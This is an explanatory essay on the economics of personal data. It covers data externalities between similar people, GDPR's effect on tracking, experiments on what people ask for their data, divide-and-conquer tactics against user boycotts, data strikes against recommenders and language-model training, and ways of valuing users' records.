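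If the shock is large enough, sharing this data makes society better off, but an intermediary can't profit from it. An intermediary makes a profit only if everyone else's data explains at least a third as much about a consumer as the full set does. Here, the benefit of the therapy differs from patient to patient, so the other patients' records alone explain nothing about any one patient. The intermediary therefore gets no discount on anyone's data, and the useful exchange never takes place.

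The opposite happens with a product that everyone values about equally. If consumers already know what they want, they learn little from each other's data, while the producer learns what it can charge. The intermediary can buy this data cheaply and resell it at a profit, and consumers are worse off.

So an intermediary finds it easiest to buy the data that people have in common, whether or not sharing it does any good. A for-profit market can trade too much of one kind of data and too little of another.

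### Does one person's choice affect what companies learn about others?

Makhdoumi, one of the economists behind the first model, points to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to *How to Overcome the Harms of Excessive Data Sharing*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the firm got data from more than 270,000 Facebook users through a personality app and ended up with information on more than 50 million. The case fits the theory only loosely, because Facebook at the time let apps collect some data about a user's friends directly. Much of the information therefore came from users sharing their friends' records rather than from statistical inference.

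GDPR, which took effect in Europe on 25 May 2018, offers a better test. Before then, people who wanted to avoid tracking could delete their cookies or use a blocker. A company that tracked visitors across travel websites still received a record of each visit, but under a new identifier every time. A cautious traveller who searched five times looked like five people who had each searched once. Under GDPR the same traveller could refuse consent, and the company would receive no record of the visits.

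In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used data from a company that predicts whether visitors to travel sites will buy and shows advertisements to those who probably won't. They compared sites in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia between April and July 2018. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first to remove seasonal swings that affected both.

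After GDPR, the number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5 percent, and recorded searches fell by about 11 percent. The people who remained were easier to track. The share of European cookies that reappeared four weeks later rose by about 8 percent, or half a percentage point, from about 6 percent before GDPR. Advertisers raised their bids by around 12 percent on average. Revenue seems to have fallen, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The company's predictions did not become significantly worse.

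The higher bids make sense if advertisers could now see more clearly which advertisements worked. Suppose five people click on an advertisement and three of them buy, but one buyer uses a blocker that hides the purchase. The advertiser sees two sales from five clicks, or 40 percent. If the person with the blocker refuses consent and never sees the advertisement, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50 percent, and is willing to pay more for each click.

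These results show that one person's privacy decision can change what a company learns about other people. But as Aridor and colleagues point out, the effect is the reverse of the one in the theory, where people who sell their data expose those who refuse. On the travel sites, people who refused exposed those who stayed, because the data no longer included the refusers' misleading records. The study therefore supports the general idea of a data externality, but it does not test whether prices fall as more people sell.

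The evidence also comes from only one industry over a few months. Some websites had not complied with the law, and the publicity around it may have changed people's behaviour. A 12.5 percent fall in cookies does not mean that one person in eight refused, because a single person with a blocker could generate many cookies. Still, a good number of people protected their data once it became easy, which is evidence against the idea that hardly anyone cares.

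### How much it takes to persuade people

The theory's main warning applies only if people differ in how much they value privacy. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, measured those differences in an experiment with 2,583 members of an online survey panel. Participants answered questions about smartwatches and about themselves. They learned only afterwards that a smartwatch company wanted their answers, and they could then tick the ones they were willing to share. Each answer they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. The card's value varied between participants, which let Lin estimate their *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up.

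The experiment separated two reasons people withhold data. They may dislike handing over information whatever happens to it, which Lin calls an intrinsic preference, or they may worry about what the company will do with it, an instrumental preference. In one group, the reward didn't depend on what the answers revealed, so only the intrinsic preference should have mattered. In the other, people had a better chance of winning if their answers showed a high income or a plan to buy a digital device, and a worse chance if not.

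When the company offered nothing, 50 percent of participants in the first group shared their gender, 36 percent their income and 29 percent information about their children. An average reward of 33 cents per answer raised these figures to 70, 56 and 53 percent. The average intrinsic willingness to accept ranged from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about children, and was about $10 for a whole profile. But to persuade 97.5 percent of people to share a profile, a company would have to offer nearly $30.

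People differ a great deal in their willingness to share data, but they are hard to tell apart. No personal characteristic that Lin examined, such as education or income, had more than a weak correlation with that willingness. This suggests that people who guard their data closely are often much like those who sell it, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to go wrong in that situation. The dollar amounts are less certain, because members of a survey panel may be unusually relaxed about personal questions and some people value a lottery ticket at less than its average payout.

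Lin then simulated a company that uses the answers to set a different smartwatch price for each customer. The company lost about $1.44 in profit per customer by using only the answers people would share for free. Customers withheld about five answers each on average, so the company could afford to pay about 27 cents per answer. On average, people wanted more than that for every item except gender and age. The company would lose money if it tried to buy the missing answers from everyone.

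The company could do better by buying data from only a few people. About 61 percent of the lost profit came from not knowing how customers' characteristics relate to the prices they will pay, and a company can learn that from a sample. Lin calculates that buying complete profiles is worthwhile if the company needs them from no more than about 7 percent of its customers. The other 93 percent would be paid nothing, even though the company would use what it learned to set their prices too. This is the externality the theory describes, but the result comes from a simulation and depends on such a small sample being good enough.

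The externality disappears when the company applies its pricing model to a particular customer, because it then needs that person's own characteristics, which Lin assumes other people's profiles don't reveal. The externality was limited in the same way in the model with an intermediary, where data that identifies people kept some of its price.

The two kinds of preference also raise a doubt about Acemoglu and colleagues' formula. Someone who hides their income to avoid a higher price has less reason to do so once a company can guess it from the neighbours' data, but someone who just dislikes showing strangers a payslip may dislike it as much as before. The formula fits the second person less well because it assumes that a user's loss depends only on how well the platform can predict. If many people simply dislike sharing, prices should fall more slowly than the formula implies. Neither this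 experiment nor the travel study measured how far a real price falls when more people sell.

### Too much sharing or too little

Many economists have argued that markets produce too little sharing of data. Acemoglu and colleagues give as examples Hal Varian, for many years Google's chief economist, and Jones and Tonetti. The case for more sharing is that data is nonrival, meaning that one company's use of it doesn't prevent another's, so much of its value is lost if only one company uses it. Jones and Tonetti argue that companies keep data to themselves because they fear that a competitor would use it to replace them.

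Consumers have no such fear. If they owned their data, they could sell it to every company that wanted it, and would hold back only where the loss of privacy outweighed the payment. Tonetti is therefore wary of laws that let companies keep the data but forbid them to pass it on. In a research summary from the American Economic Association, Tonetti says such a law protects privacy "in a really costly way", since it prevents wide use of the data.

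The two camps agree more than their conclusions suggest. An early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper also found that companies may not adequately respect consumers' privacy. According to *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Varian saw in 1996 that reselling data could harm the person it came from, because that person's interests differ from those of the third party that buys it.

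The two models differ on who bears the loss of privacy. Jones and Tonetti expect consumers to strike the right balance, which requires each person to bear the whole loss from selling their own data. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, part of the loss falls on people who resemble the seller, and the seller has no reason to consider it. The case for letting each person decide whether to sell is weaker when people's data overlaps more closely and when they differ more in how they value privacy.

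The two models also differ in who could use the data. Acemoglu and colleagues count the platform's gain as the whole social benefit of the information, although they note that their results would hold if users received some of that gain. Their model has no outside researchers or rival companies that would benefit from a copy. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, many companies could make better products with the same data, so society loses whenever a company withholds a copy.

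The value of sharing data also depends on how it is used. Medical records can help researchers find a new treatment, which is a strong argument for sharing them widely. Data that helps a shop charge each customer the most they will pay mainly moves money from customers to the shop, and Bergemann and colleagues show that it can leave the shop and its customers worse off in total. Too much sharing seems the more relevant worry for much of the data that platforms and brokers use to target people, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of medical records without considering their use.

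The camps are also partly discussing different transactions. One is concerned with how much data companies take from people, and the other with how much companies share with each other. Both could be right to complain about an app that collects too many people's movements for too little in return, then refuses to share the data with a city that wants to plan its bus routes.

The two papers do conflict over consumer ownership, the remedy that Jones and Tonetti favour. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, users already own their data, and the platform can't take it without their agreement. Ownership lets each sister refuse to sell her own record, but gives her no say over what her sister's record reveals about her.

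## Why users do not bargain as a group on their own

The two sisters in Acemoglu and colleagues' model deal with the platform separately, so each can withhold only her own record. Together they could withhold both, which is a much bigger threat because either record contains much of the information in the other.

### What two people could gain by selling together

Suppose again that the sisters' types have a correlation of 0.9. The figures for the sisters follow from the published model's formulas. Both records together give the platform information worth 1.25. One record alone gives it about 0.90, so the second adds only 0.35. Once one sister has sold, the other can withhold only that 0.35, whereas together they can withhold the full 1.25.

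If each sister has a v of 0.5, trade is efficient. But a sister who deals alone receives 0.11 for her record and loses privacy worth 0.31, so she is 0.20 worse off than she would be with no market.

An agent who negotiated for both sisters could get them a better deal. The two records together are worth 1.25 to the platform, and the sisters value the privacy they would lose at 0.63, so selling both creates a gain of about 0.63. If the sisters and the platform split that gain equally, each sister receives 0.47 and is 0.16 better off.

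Tougher negotiating by each sister on her own would not achieve this. Suppose that each bargains separately, expects the other to sell, and wins half of the gain from her own sale:

| How the sisters deal with the platform | Each sister receives | Each sister's net result | Platform's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts the platform's offer | 0.11 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| Each bargains alone and wins half of the gain from her own sale | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.79 |
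| One agent bargains for both and wins half of the total gain | 0.47 | +0.16 | 0.31 |

The equal split is an assumption, and a real platform might insist on a larger share. But even an agent who only recovered the sisters' losses would get each of them 0.31, nearly three times what each gets alone.

### How a platform can break a boycott

When each sister has a v of 1.5 and the platform offers 0.33 for each record, both are better off if both refuse. They may seem to need no agent for this, because a sister who expects the other to refuse would want 0.75 for her record and would turn down 0.33. The boycott then holds as long as each trusts the other to refuse.

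The platform can break the sisters' joint refusal by raising one of its offers. It offers the first sister slightly more than 0.75, which is worth accepting whatever the second does. The second sister can work out that the first will sell and that refusing would then protect only 0.33 worth of her own privacy, so she accepts 0.33. The platform spends about 1.08 on information worth 1.25 and keeps about 0.17. Both sisters would have been better off holding out, including the one who got about 0.75, because she loses privacy worth 0.94.

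Economists call this tactic *divide and conquer*. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied it in settings where one party contracts with many others and their deals affect one another. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, illustrates the result with two people who each lose 1 if both sign a contract, while a person who signs alone loses 2. If the buyer offers each of them 1, both might sign, but both might also refuse. To be certain that both sign, the buyer must pay one of them 2 and the other 1. When people are more willing to sign if others do, the cheapest offers that are sure to work are unequal, even if the people are identical. Segal and Whinston (2000) applied similar reasoning to a company that keeps a competitor out by signing up enough customers to exclusive contracts.

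A larger boycott can be easier to break. If ten people resemble one another as closely as the sisters do, and each has a v of 1.5, the platform still pays the first person 0.75, but it pays the second 0.33, the third 0.20 and the tenth about 0.05. It spends 1.88 in all on information worth 8.28. The intermediary that approaches consumers one by one in Bergemann and colleagues' model benefits from the same falling prices.

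Divide and conquer does not always work. If the sisters' v is above about 1.8, the first record costs more than the platform can earn by breaking the boycott, so people who care a lot about privacy can hold out on trust alone. A rule that everyone must get the same offer would also protect the sisters when v is 1.5, because paying 0.75 twice costs more than 1.25. It would not protect the group of ten, whose records would cost 7.50 in total.

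Divide and conquer can fail when buyers cannot see one another's offers, as Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016) show in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*. The second sister gives in only because she knows what the first was offered.

Being able to talk to each other does not always help people bargain as a group. In *Naked Exclusion*, a laboratory experiment by the economists Landeo and Spier, a seller tried to sign buyers to exclusive contracts. When the seller had to treat all buyers alike, they got better terms if they could talk beforehand. But when the seller could make unequal offers, it used divide and conquer more often if the buyers could talk.

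A promise that is expensive to break reliably stops the platform. If each sister left a deposit of 0.20 that she would forfeit by selling, the platform would have to cover that loss as well, and its profit of 0.17 would disappear. Farmers' cooperatives have used similar contracts, under which a member who sells elsewhere owes damages. But someone has to draft and enforce such a pact, and an agreement among sellers on price can break antitrust law.

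### Small stakes and large numbers

Users rarely organise a boycott of this kind, so platforms have seldom had to pay to end one. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest don't automatically act on it, because those who do nothing benefit as much as those who do the work. One member of a small group may gain enough to do the work alone, but in a large group each person gets a small share of the benefit and makes little difference to the result.

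Suppose a campaign could win every user $50 a year, and an evening of volunteering raised its chance of success by one in a million. The volunteer's own expected gain would be $0.00005 a year. The expected gain to all users together would be far larger, but they have no way to pay the volunteer for it.

Users of online services fit Olson's description closely. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes companies gathering data through billions of exchanges that each seem to matter little. If campaigners win a better privacy setting, everyone gets it. In 2012 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, including one on sharing data with Instagram. The vote would be binding only if 30 percent of users, or about 300 million people, took part. Fewer than 700,000 voted, and almost nine in ten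 of them opposed the changes. Facebook adopted the changes and abolished the votes.

Better competition would not solve this problem. Users in Cong and Mayer's model can switch platforms at no cost, and they still ignore their effect on one another.

Data sellers also face a difficulty beyond the one Olson describes. His free rider enjoys the benefit without doing the work, but a data seller who abandons a boycott can also charge more, because a record is worth more when others are missing. In the sisters' case, the price of the first record is more than twice that of the second.

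Olson observed that large organisations survive by forcing people to join or by giving members something outsiders can't get. Some trade unions made membership a condition of the job, and American farm groups sold their members insurance. Nobody can require users to join a data union before they open an account, though the union could offer cash to members only.

Olson's argument can make people seem more passive than they are. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia, and surveys in Europe and the United States have found that between 28 and 35 percent of consumers had boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons. The argument better explains why users seldom keep up a demanding campaign for years than why they would not protest at all.

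### Why data is harder to withhold than work

Users often don't know what data a company collects or who else receives it, whereas workers on strike know what their employer wants and can stop supplying it. Even the FTC could not get a full list of recipients, so a group of users would struggle to find out whether a company had kept its side of a bargain.

A strike also does little about the data a platform already has. *Data Leverage* (2020), a study of how the public might put pressure on technology companies, concludes that a strike's effect will depend on how well regulation can make companies delete their models or retrain them regularly. Until a company does so, its model keeps what it learned from data that users have since erased. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, but the right has exceptions and applies to one person at a time. When Stack Overflow, a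 question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their own answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of those users. A strike should work faster where data goes out of date quickly, as it does in a service that reports traffic jams.

People who leave a platform can lose touch with friends, customers or colleagues. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes how the journalist Kashmir Hill tried to live without the biggest technology companies. She was miserable for six weeks, and the companies noticed nothing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this kind of dependence among American university students in 2023. The students wanted nearly $60 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while others at their university stayed. Yet they would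 have paid almost $30 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many people may therefore stay on a service they would be glad to see everyone quit.

Users also want different things, as the wide spread of prices in Lin's experiment suggests. A representative who negotiates a high price pleases members who want cash but may do nothing for those who want data collection to stop.

In theory, members could settle such differences by paying one another. If one sister has a v of 0.5 and the other a v of 3, the second loses about 1.2 when the first sells. The platform would pay the first sister at most about 0.90 for her record, and she would lose 0.25 by giving it up, so she would gain at most about 0.65 by selling. The second sister could therefore pay her 0.66 not to sell and still be better off. Sisters might manage this, but among a million strangers, anyone could claim to be about to sell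 and ask for money not to.

Some people want to give their work away. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* acknowledges that one group's open data may reduce another group's bargaining power. For example, an author who wants to charge for an encyclopedia entry has to compete with Wikipedia, which volunteers write for free.

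### How many people a data strike needs

In a *data strike*, people withhold their data from a company without having to give up its service, for instance by deleting their history and browsing privately. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated how much a strike would harm a recommender, the software that suggests what to watch or buy next.

They used a public set of 1 million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. They chose strikers at random, removed their ratings and trained a standard recommender on the rest. They tried 16 sizes of strike and repeated each one 250 times. They scored the recommender by holding back some ratings and counting how many of the films that people had rated 4 or 5 stars appeared at the top of those people's lists. Strikers could still use the service, but they saw films ranked by average rating instead of a personal list.

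With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4 percent of the well-liked films. A strike by 30 percent of users lowered this to 76.7 percent. A list with no personalisation scores about 76 percent, so the strike destroyed half of what personalisation added. A strike by 37.5 percent of users cut performance to that of a method from 1999. Small drops like these can be expensive. Vincent and his co-authors cite an estimate that personalised recommendations bring Netflix $1 billion in revenue.

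A boycott did far more damage. When 30 percent of users deleted their data and also left, the score fell to 53.9 percent, mainly because users who had left no longer added to it.

Strikes were weaker against a larger dataset of 20 million ratings. A strike by 30 percent of users, or 41,400 people, removed 37 percent of the benefit of personalisation, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. Everyone else lost only 4.2 percent of the benefit, compared with 25.4 percent in the smaller dataset, because their ratings already reflected most of the strikers' tastes. It took a strike by 77 percent of users to hurt the others as much as in the smaller dataset. Large platforms have far more data, so a strike would hurt them mostly through the poorer service that strikers receive.

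A group with unusual tastes can do more harm by striking, but mostly to users like its own members. When half of the women in the data went on strike, recommendations for the other women worsened about four times as much as those for men. For users under 18, the ratio was nine to one. Worse recommendations could drive women to a competing service, as organisers might hope, but could also deter potential strikers who don't want to harm other women.

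Vincent and colleagues consider a 30 percent strike realistic because of surveys on political consumption. This seems too optimistic, because those surveys counted people who had avoided or favoured any product, whereas a data strike needs all its participants to act against one company at about the same time. At Netflix, 30 percent meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Their simulation also assumes that strikers can delete their old data, and it does not address how anyone would organise them.

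Vincent and Hecht propose that users give their data to a competitor instead (*Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*). Because data is nonrival, people can do this even if the first company keeps its copy. But it requires a competitor that can use the data and that people trust more.

The closest test for the language models behind chatbots concerns websites rather than users. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell the programs that collect web pages to stay away. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained one model on a large collection of web text and another on the same collection without sites that had opted out by January 2025, which made it 8 percent smaller. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5 percent and the second 42.8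 percent. Removing another 1,158 news publishers left the average at 42.6 percent.

One reason users do not bargain as a group is that other sites republish the same material. Removing the sites that had opted out, including the New York Times, reduced the share of documents containing a 50-word match with New York Times pages only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. Specialised sources were harder to replace, and leaving out major medical publishers hurt performance on medical questions. A group that supplies rare knowledge may therefore have more bargaining power than a much larger group that writes about everyday subjects.

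However, the test used models with only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), far smaller than today's leading systems. Both models scored 32 percent on a well-known multiple-choice exam, where guessing would earn 25 percent. Comparing models this weak may not show how much the missing text was worth.

### What real protests have won

Users have forced concessions when they could leave easily and the company could meet their demand with little sacrifice. In January 2017, a campaign to delete Uber, the ride-hailing app, led hundreds of thousands of people to stop using it within days, by the company's account. Riders could switch to Lyft, and Uber lost fares at once. Uber's chief executive left President Trump's business advisory council the same week.

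In January 2021, Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp told users to accept new privacy terms or lose access. Users objected, and millions installed Signal or Telegram, which they could do without giving up WhatsApp or their contacts there. WhatsApp postponed its deadline by three months and later dropped its threat to restrict people who did not accept, but it kept the new terms.

The Reddit blackout of 2023 was better organised. That April, Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which outside software uses to read and post on the site. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, said that Reddit should not have to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. But the charges also hit independent phone apps that many users preferred to Reddit's own. The developer of Apollo, one of the most popular, expected a bill of about $20 million a year.

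On 12 June, volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities, most of them for two days. This partly solved Olson's problem, because a few thousand moderators could shut out millions of readers without persuading each one. But the moderators controlled the communities only with Reddit's permission, and closing a community did not delete its content. Huffman told staff that the protest had not significantly affected revenue. When some communities stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them, and most reopened.

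The charges took effect on 1 July, and Apollo shut down. Reddit did exempt non-commercial apps for people with disabilities and kept moderators' tools free. The protesters had mainly wanted to save the apps, and payment for users' posts was not among their central demands. Reddit later licensed those posts to AI developers on terms that neither the moderators nor the users had negotiated.

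## What users' data is worth and what users receive for it

Reddit's users got nothing when the company licensed their posts, but we can't infer from that how much a negotiator could have won for them. Published estimates of what a person's data is worth range from under a dollar to hundreds of dollars a year, largely because they measure four different things.

A platform's revenue per user is its revenue divided by its number of users, but estimating the marginal value of one person's record requires a model or an experiment. Experiments can also measure willingness to accept, which is the price at which a person would give up the data. Economists measure the value of the free service to its users by offering them money to stop using it.

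These amounts can differ widely. A platform might earn $60 a year from advertising to one user, yet lose little if it deleted that user's record. The same user might ask for $10 to give the same details to a stranger, and refuse $300 to give up the service for a year.

### What an equal share of the profit would come to

For 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion, almost 98 percent of it from advertising, and 3.58 billion daily users that December. That is about $56 per person. Meta estimates the number of users from account activity on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and counts a person who uses several of these apps once. Based on the quarterly results that Meta (2026) has published since then, revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $242 billion, or $67 per person.

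Most of this money pays for running the company. In 2025 Meta spent $118 billion, or $33 per daily user, and kept an operating profit of $83 billion. If it had divided some of that profit equally, each daily user would have received the following:

| Share of 2025 operating profit paid out | Payment per person for the year |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $2.33 |
| 25 percent | $5.82 |
| 50 percent | $11.63 |
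| All of it | $23.26 |

Users could argue that they should not have to cover the $19 billion loss from Meta's headset business. The apps alone made $28.62 per person. Profit was lower in the third quarter of 2026, after a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with 48 American states over teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Without that charge, the quarter's operating profit would have been about $6.29 per person, so the yearly figure would still be around $25.

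Countries differ widely from the worldwide average. Customers in the United States and Canada supplied 39 percent of Meta's revenue in 2025, or about $200 per resident of the two countries. Meta sorts revenue by the advertiser's address, and some of these customers were advertising to people elsewhere, but an American user almost certainly brings in much more than an Indian one. Paying users in proportion to the revenue they bring in would therefore give the most to people in rich countries, although an equal payment to everyone would make the most difference to people in poor ones.

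All these figures overstate what the data itself earns, because Meta also sells its users' attention. An advertisement for soap would earn some revenue even if Meta knew nothing about the person who saw it.

### What one record is worth

Dividing profit by the number of users treats every record as equally valuable. A simple method called *leave-one-out* values each record separately by removing it and measuring how much worse the platform does. This undervalues records that overlap. In the example of the two sisters, the platform loses only 0.35 if one sister's record is removed, although the two records together are worth 1.25. Crediting each sister with 0.35 therefore leaves 0.55 credited to neither.

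*Data Shapley*, a method borrowed from game theory, averages what a record adds over every order in which the records could arrive. Each sister's record adds 0.90 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so each gets 0.625, and the two shares add up to the records' combined value of 1.25. This split seems fair, but the values may not work as market prices. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows that under either method, sellers with private information can gain by misreporting it. A payment rule from auction theory removes that incentive, but it still takes a lot of computing.

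In *The Value of Data Records*, Galperti, Levkun and Perego (2022) study a platform that uses records to influence someone else's decision. A made-up example illustrates their method. An online marketplace hosts one seller and wants its buyers to save as much as possible so that they come back. Ten buyers would pay up to $1 for the product and thirty would pay up to $2. The marketplace knows each buyer's limit, but the seller knows only how many buyers have each limit.

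If the marketplace reveals everything, the seller charges each buyer the most they will pay, and nobody saves anything. If it reveals nothing, the seller charges $2, because thirty sales at $2 bring in more than forty at $1, and again nobody saves. The marketplace does better by putting the ten $1 buyers in a group with ten of the $2 buyers and telling the seller only who is in the group. The seller earns $20 from this group whether it charges $1 or $2. If it charges $1, the ten people who would have paid $2 save $1 each.

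The $2 buyers receive all of these savings, but their records are worth nothing to the marketplace. It already has more $2 buyers than it can place in the cheap group, so another one would pay $2. Another $1 buyer would let the marketplace move one more $2 buyer into the cheap group, saving that buyer $1, so each $1 buyer's record is worth $1.

With more $1 buyers, the values change places:

| Buyers in the database | Value of each $1 record | Value of each $2 record | Total savings |
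|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at $1, thirty at $2 | $1 | $0 | $10 |
| Forty at $1, thirty at $2 | $0 | $1 | $30 |

In the second database the seller would charge everyone $1 anyway, so adding another $1 buyer helps nobody. Galperti and colleagues prove a general "scarcity principle", which says that a type of record never becomes more valuable as its share of the database grows, and often becomes less valuable.

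To find these values in larger cases, they write the platform's problem as a *linear programme*, a problem of finding the highest total possible within certain limits. One limit is the number of records of each type, and another is that the seller must be willing to charge the price the platform recommends. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its *dual*, whose solution gives the amount the total would rise if each limit were loosened by one unit. For the limit on a type of record, that amount is the value of one such record. The values of all the records in the database add up to the platform's total payoff, just as ten records at $1 and thirty at $0 add up to $10.

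The result depends on whose side the platform is on. Let *r* be the weight it gives to the seller's profit, with the rest going to buyers' savings, and let *p* be the price the seller would charge if it had to charge everyone the same. When *r* is below one half, the record of a buyer who would pay *w* is worth

(1 − r)w if w is less than p

rp + (1 − r)(w − p) if w is p or more

With *r* = 0 and *p* = 3, a buyer's record is worth 2 if the buyer would pay 2, and nothing if the buyer would pay 3. When *r* is one half or more, the platform tells the seller everything. Each record is then worth *rw*, so the buyers who would pay the most have the most valuable records.

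Platforms do hold back information in this way. Uber, for example, hides riders' destinations from drivers, which stops drivers from turning down the trips they like least. Riders whose destinations are popular with drivers make it easier for Uber to find cars for other riders.

This effect of one record on another is separate from the data externality in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Here a buyer's record contains no information about anyone else's tastes, and records affect one another only because the platform groups them. The method values a record for its use in dealing with the person it describes. When a platform uses records to learn general patterns, one more record may still add almost nothing.

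If a court that wanted to compensate users split the marketplace's $10 equally, each of the forty buyers would get 25 cents. If it based payments on visible savings, all the money would go to the $2 buyers. Either way, the people whose records created the value would get too little. Galperti and colleagues leave open whether a court should care. Equal payments still have advantages, because they are simple and nobody can raise their payment by pretending to be a different kind of customer.

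### What people ask for their data

A record's value to the platform is the most the platform would pay for it. The least a person would accept for it is harder to measure, because people who expect to haggle tend to ask for more than that. Economists often avoid this problem with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. A participant names a minimum price, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the minimum, the sale goes ahead at the offered price. Exaggerating the minimum doesn't raise the price and may lose the participant a sale at a price they would have accepted.

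In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) used versions of this method in two experiments, each with 1,250 American users of X, formerly Twitter. Most participants could sell an archive of their account data, either to one buyer or on a marketplace with many buyers. In the first experiment, 67 percent were willing to sell, and in the second, 62 percent were. Nearly two thirds of those on the marketplace named a price within the range suggested to them, which ran from $0.25 to at most $2. Earlier studies typically offered $5 to $10 for people's X data in a single sale.

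These prices are not as low as they look, because sellers in the marketplace expected to sell the same archive many times. The rules required at least 25 willing buyers, so an asking price of $1 could mean $25 or more in total. The suggested range probably also pulled answers towards it. Participants had reason to take the question seriously, since they learned only at the end that nobody would collect their data. However, people who answer surveys for about a dollar may not be typical.

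*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) is a well-known study of the privacy paradox. The experiment was part of a project that gave thousands of MIT students a digital wallet. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Students' stated concern about privacy also had little influence on which wallet they chose, while the order in which the wallets appeared on the screen had a noticeable effect.

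The students' willingness to give up friends' email addresses for pizza is weak evidence of what they would accept for their own data, since the friends bore most of the harm. It is better evidence of how readily people ignore harm to others, as each sister does when she sells her data. A fellow student's email address is also not very private on a campus.

People valued their data much more when a loan depended on it. Tang's *The Value of Privacy* analysed two field experiments that a Chinese online lender ran in early 2018. In one, more than 50,000 applicants had to answer every question on the form, while about 217,000 others got a shorter form that didn't ask for their social network ID, marital status, employer's phone number or all three. Omitting both the network ID and the employer's number raised the completion rate by 1.3 percentage points, from about 31 percent. Omitting marital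 status made no difference.

In the other experiment, among some 48,000 people who had finished the form, cutting the fee by 900 yuan raised the share who took the loan by 5.4 percentage points. By that measure, dropping the two questions had about the same effect as cutting the fee by a little over 200 yuan, or $30. In a fuller model, which allows for people who get further through the form wanting the loan more, the two answers are worth $33, or 70 percent of an average day's pay.

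Tang checked whether the applicants who dropped out were hiding that they were risky borrowers. Those who answered the extra questions were no better at repaying, so risky borrowers had not been the ones to drop out. Effort didn't explain it either, because the question about the employer put off people with jobs, who could easily find the phone number, but not the unemployed. People with jobs had more to lose if the lender rang their boss about a late payment, so some of the $33 may reflect fear of debt collection more than a desire for privacy.

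The two questions also cut the lender's expected revenue from $4.88 to $4.40 per applicant and did little to reduce its losses on bad loans. The lender apparently did not know that the answers it demanded cost applicants far more than they were worth to the lender.

The amount people name also depends on whether they are selling privacy or buying it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people wanted 5.47 times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, compared with a usual ratio of about 2.92 for other goods. In a related survey, most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid advertising based on their behaviour, and most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. Economists will therefore estimate a much lower value for privacy if they ask what users would pay for it, as if the platform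 already owned the data, than if they ask what users would accept to give it up.

### Why people who care about privacy sell cheaply

The simplest explanation for the low prices is that people don't much care about privacy, whatever they tell surveys, but the evidence is mixed. In one study that Cofone cites, nearly 90 percent of people said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost as many agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers chose between two similar shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They bought from the cheaper shop and showed no preference when prices were equal. But indifferent people would not have abandoned a loan application over an employer's phone number, or refused tracking in such numbers once European law made refusing easy.

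Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, find that people who worry more about privacy also want digital services more. This may explain why they sign up as readily as people who worry less, but not why someone would sell an archive of posts for a dollar.

Another explanation is that people give in to temptation and regret it, because the reward comes today and the harm, if any, comes years later. Cofone tested this against the possibility that people can't judge the risk. People who expect to be tempted should value a way to commit in advance, while people unsure of the risk should prefer to keep the option of changing their minds. In an online field experiment, participants favoured flexibility over commitment, so Cofone concludes that uncertainty drives the behaviour.

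The X experiments support the same conclusion. In the first experiment, 60 percent of the people who refused to sell their data wanted to know who would use it, and 45 percent were unsure what it contained.

Athey and colleagues found that students who learned more about the privacy trade-offs went against their own stated preferences just as much as those who didn't. Lack of information could still explain why people sell their data cheaply, if the missing information is about the future. A notice can describe what a wallet provider collects now, but not who will buy the provider in five years or what a better algorithm will then infer. Cofone recommends both more transparency and a right to withdraw data later, and the right to withdraw fits the evidence better.

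Resigned users understand the risk but think that refusing won't help. Most American adults in the Pew survey felt they had little or no control over their data. According to models of data externalities, they may be right, because data from similar people reveals so much about them. Bergemann and colleagues use this externality to explain the privacy paradox. In their explanation, the market itself produces the low prices, so those prices aren't evidence that the market is harmless.

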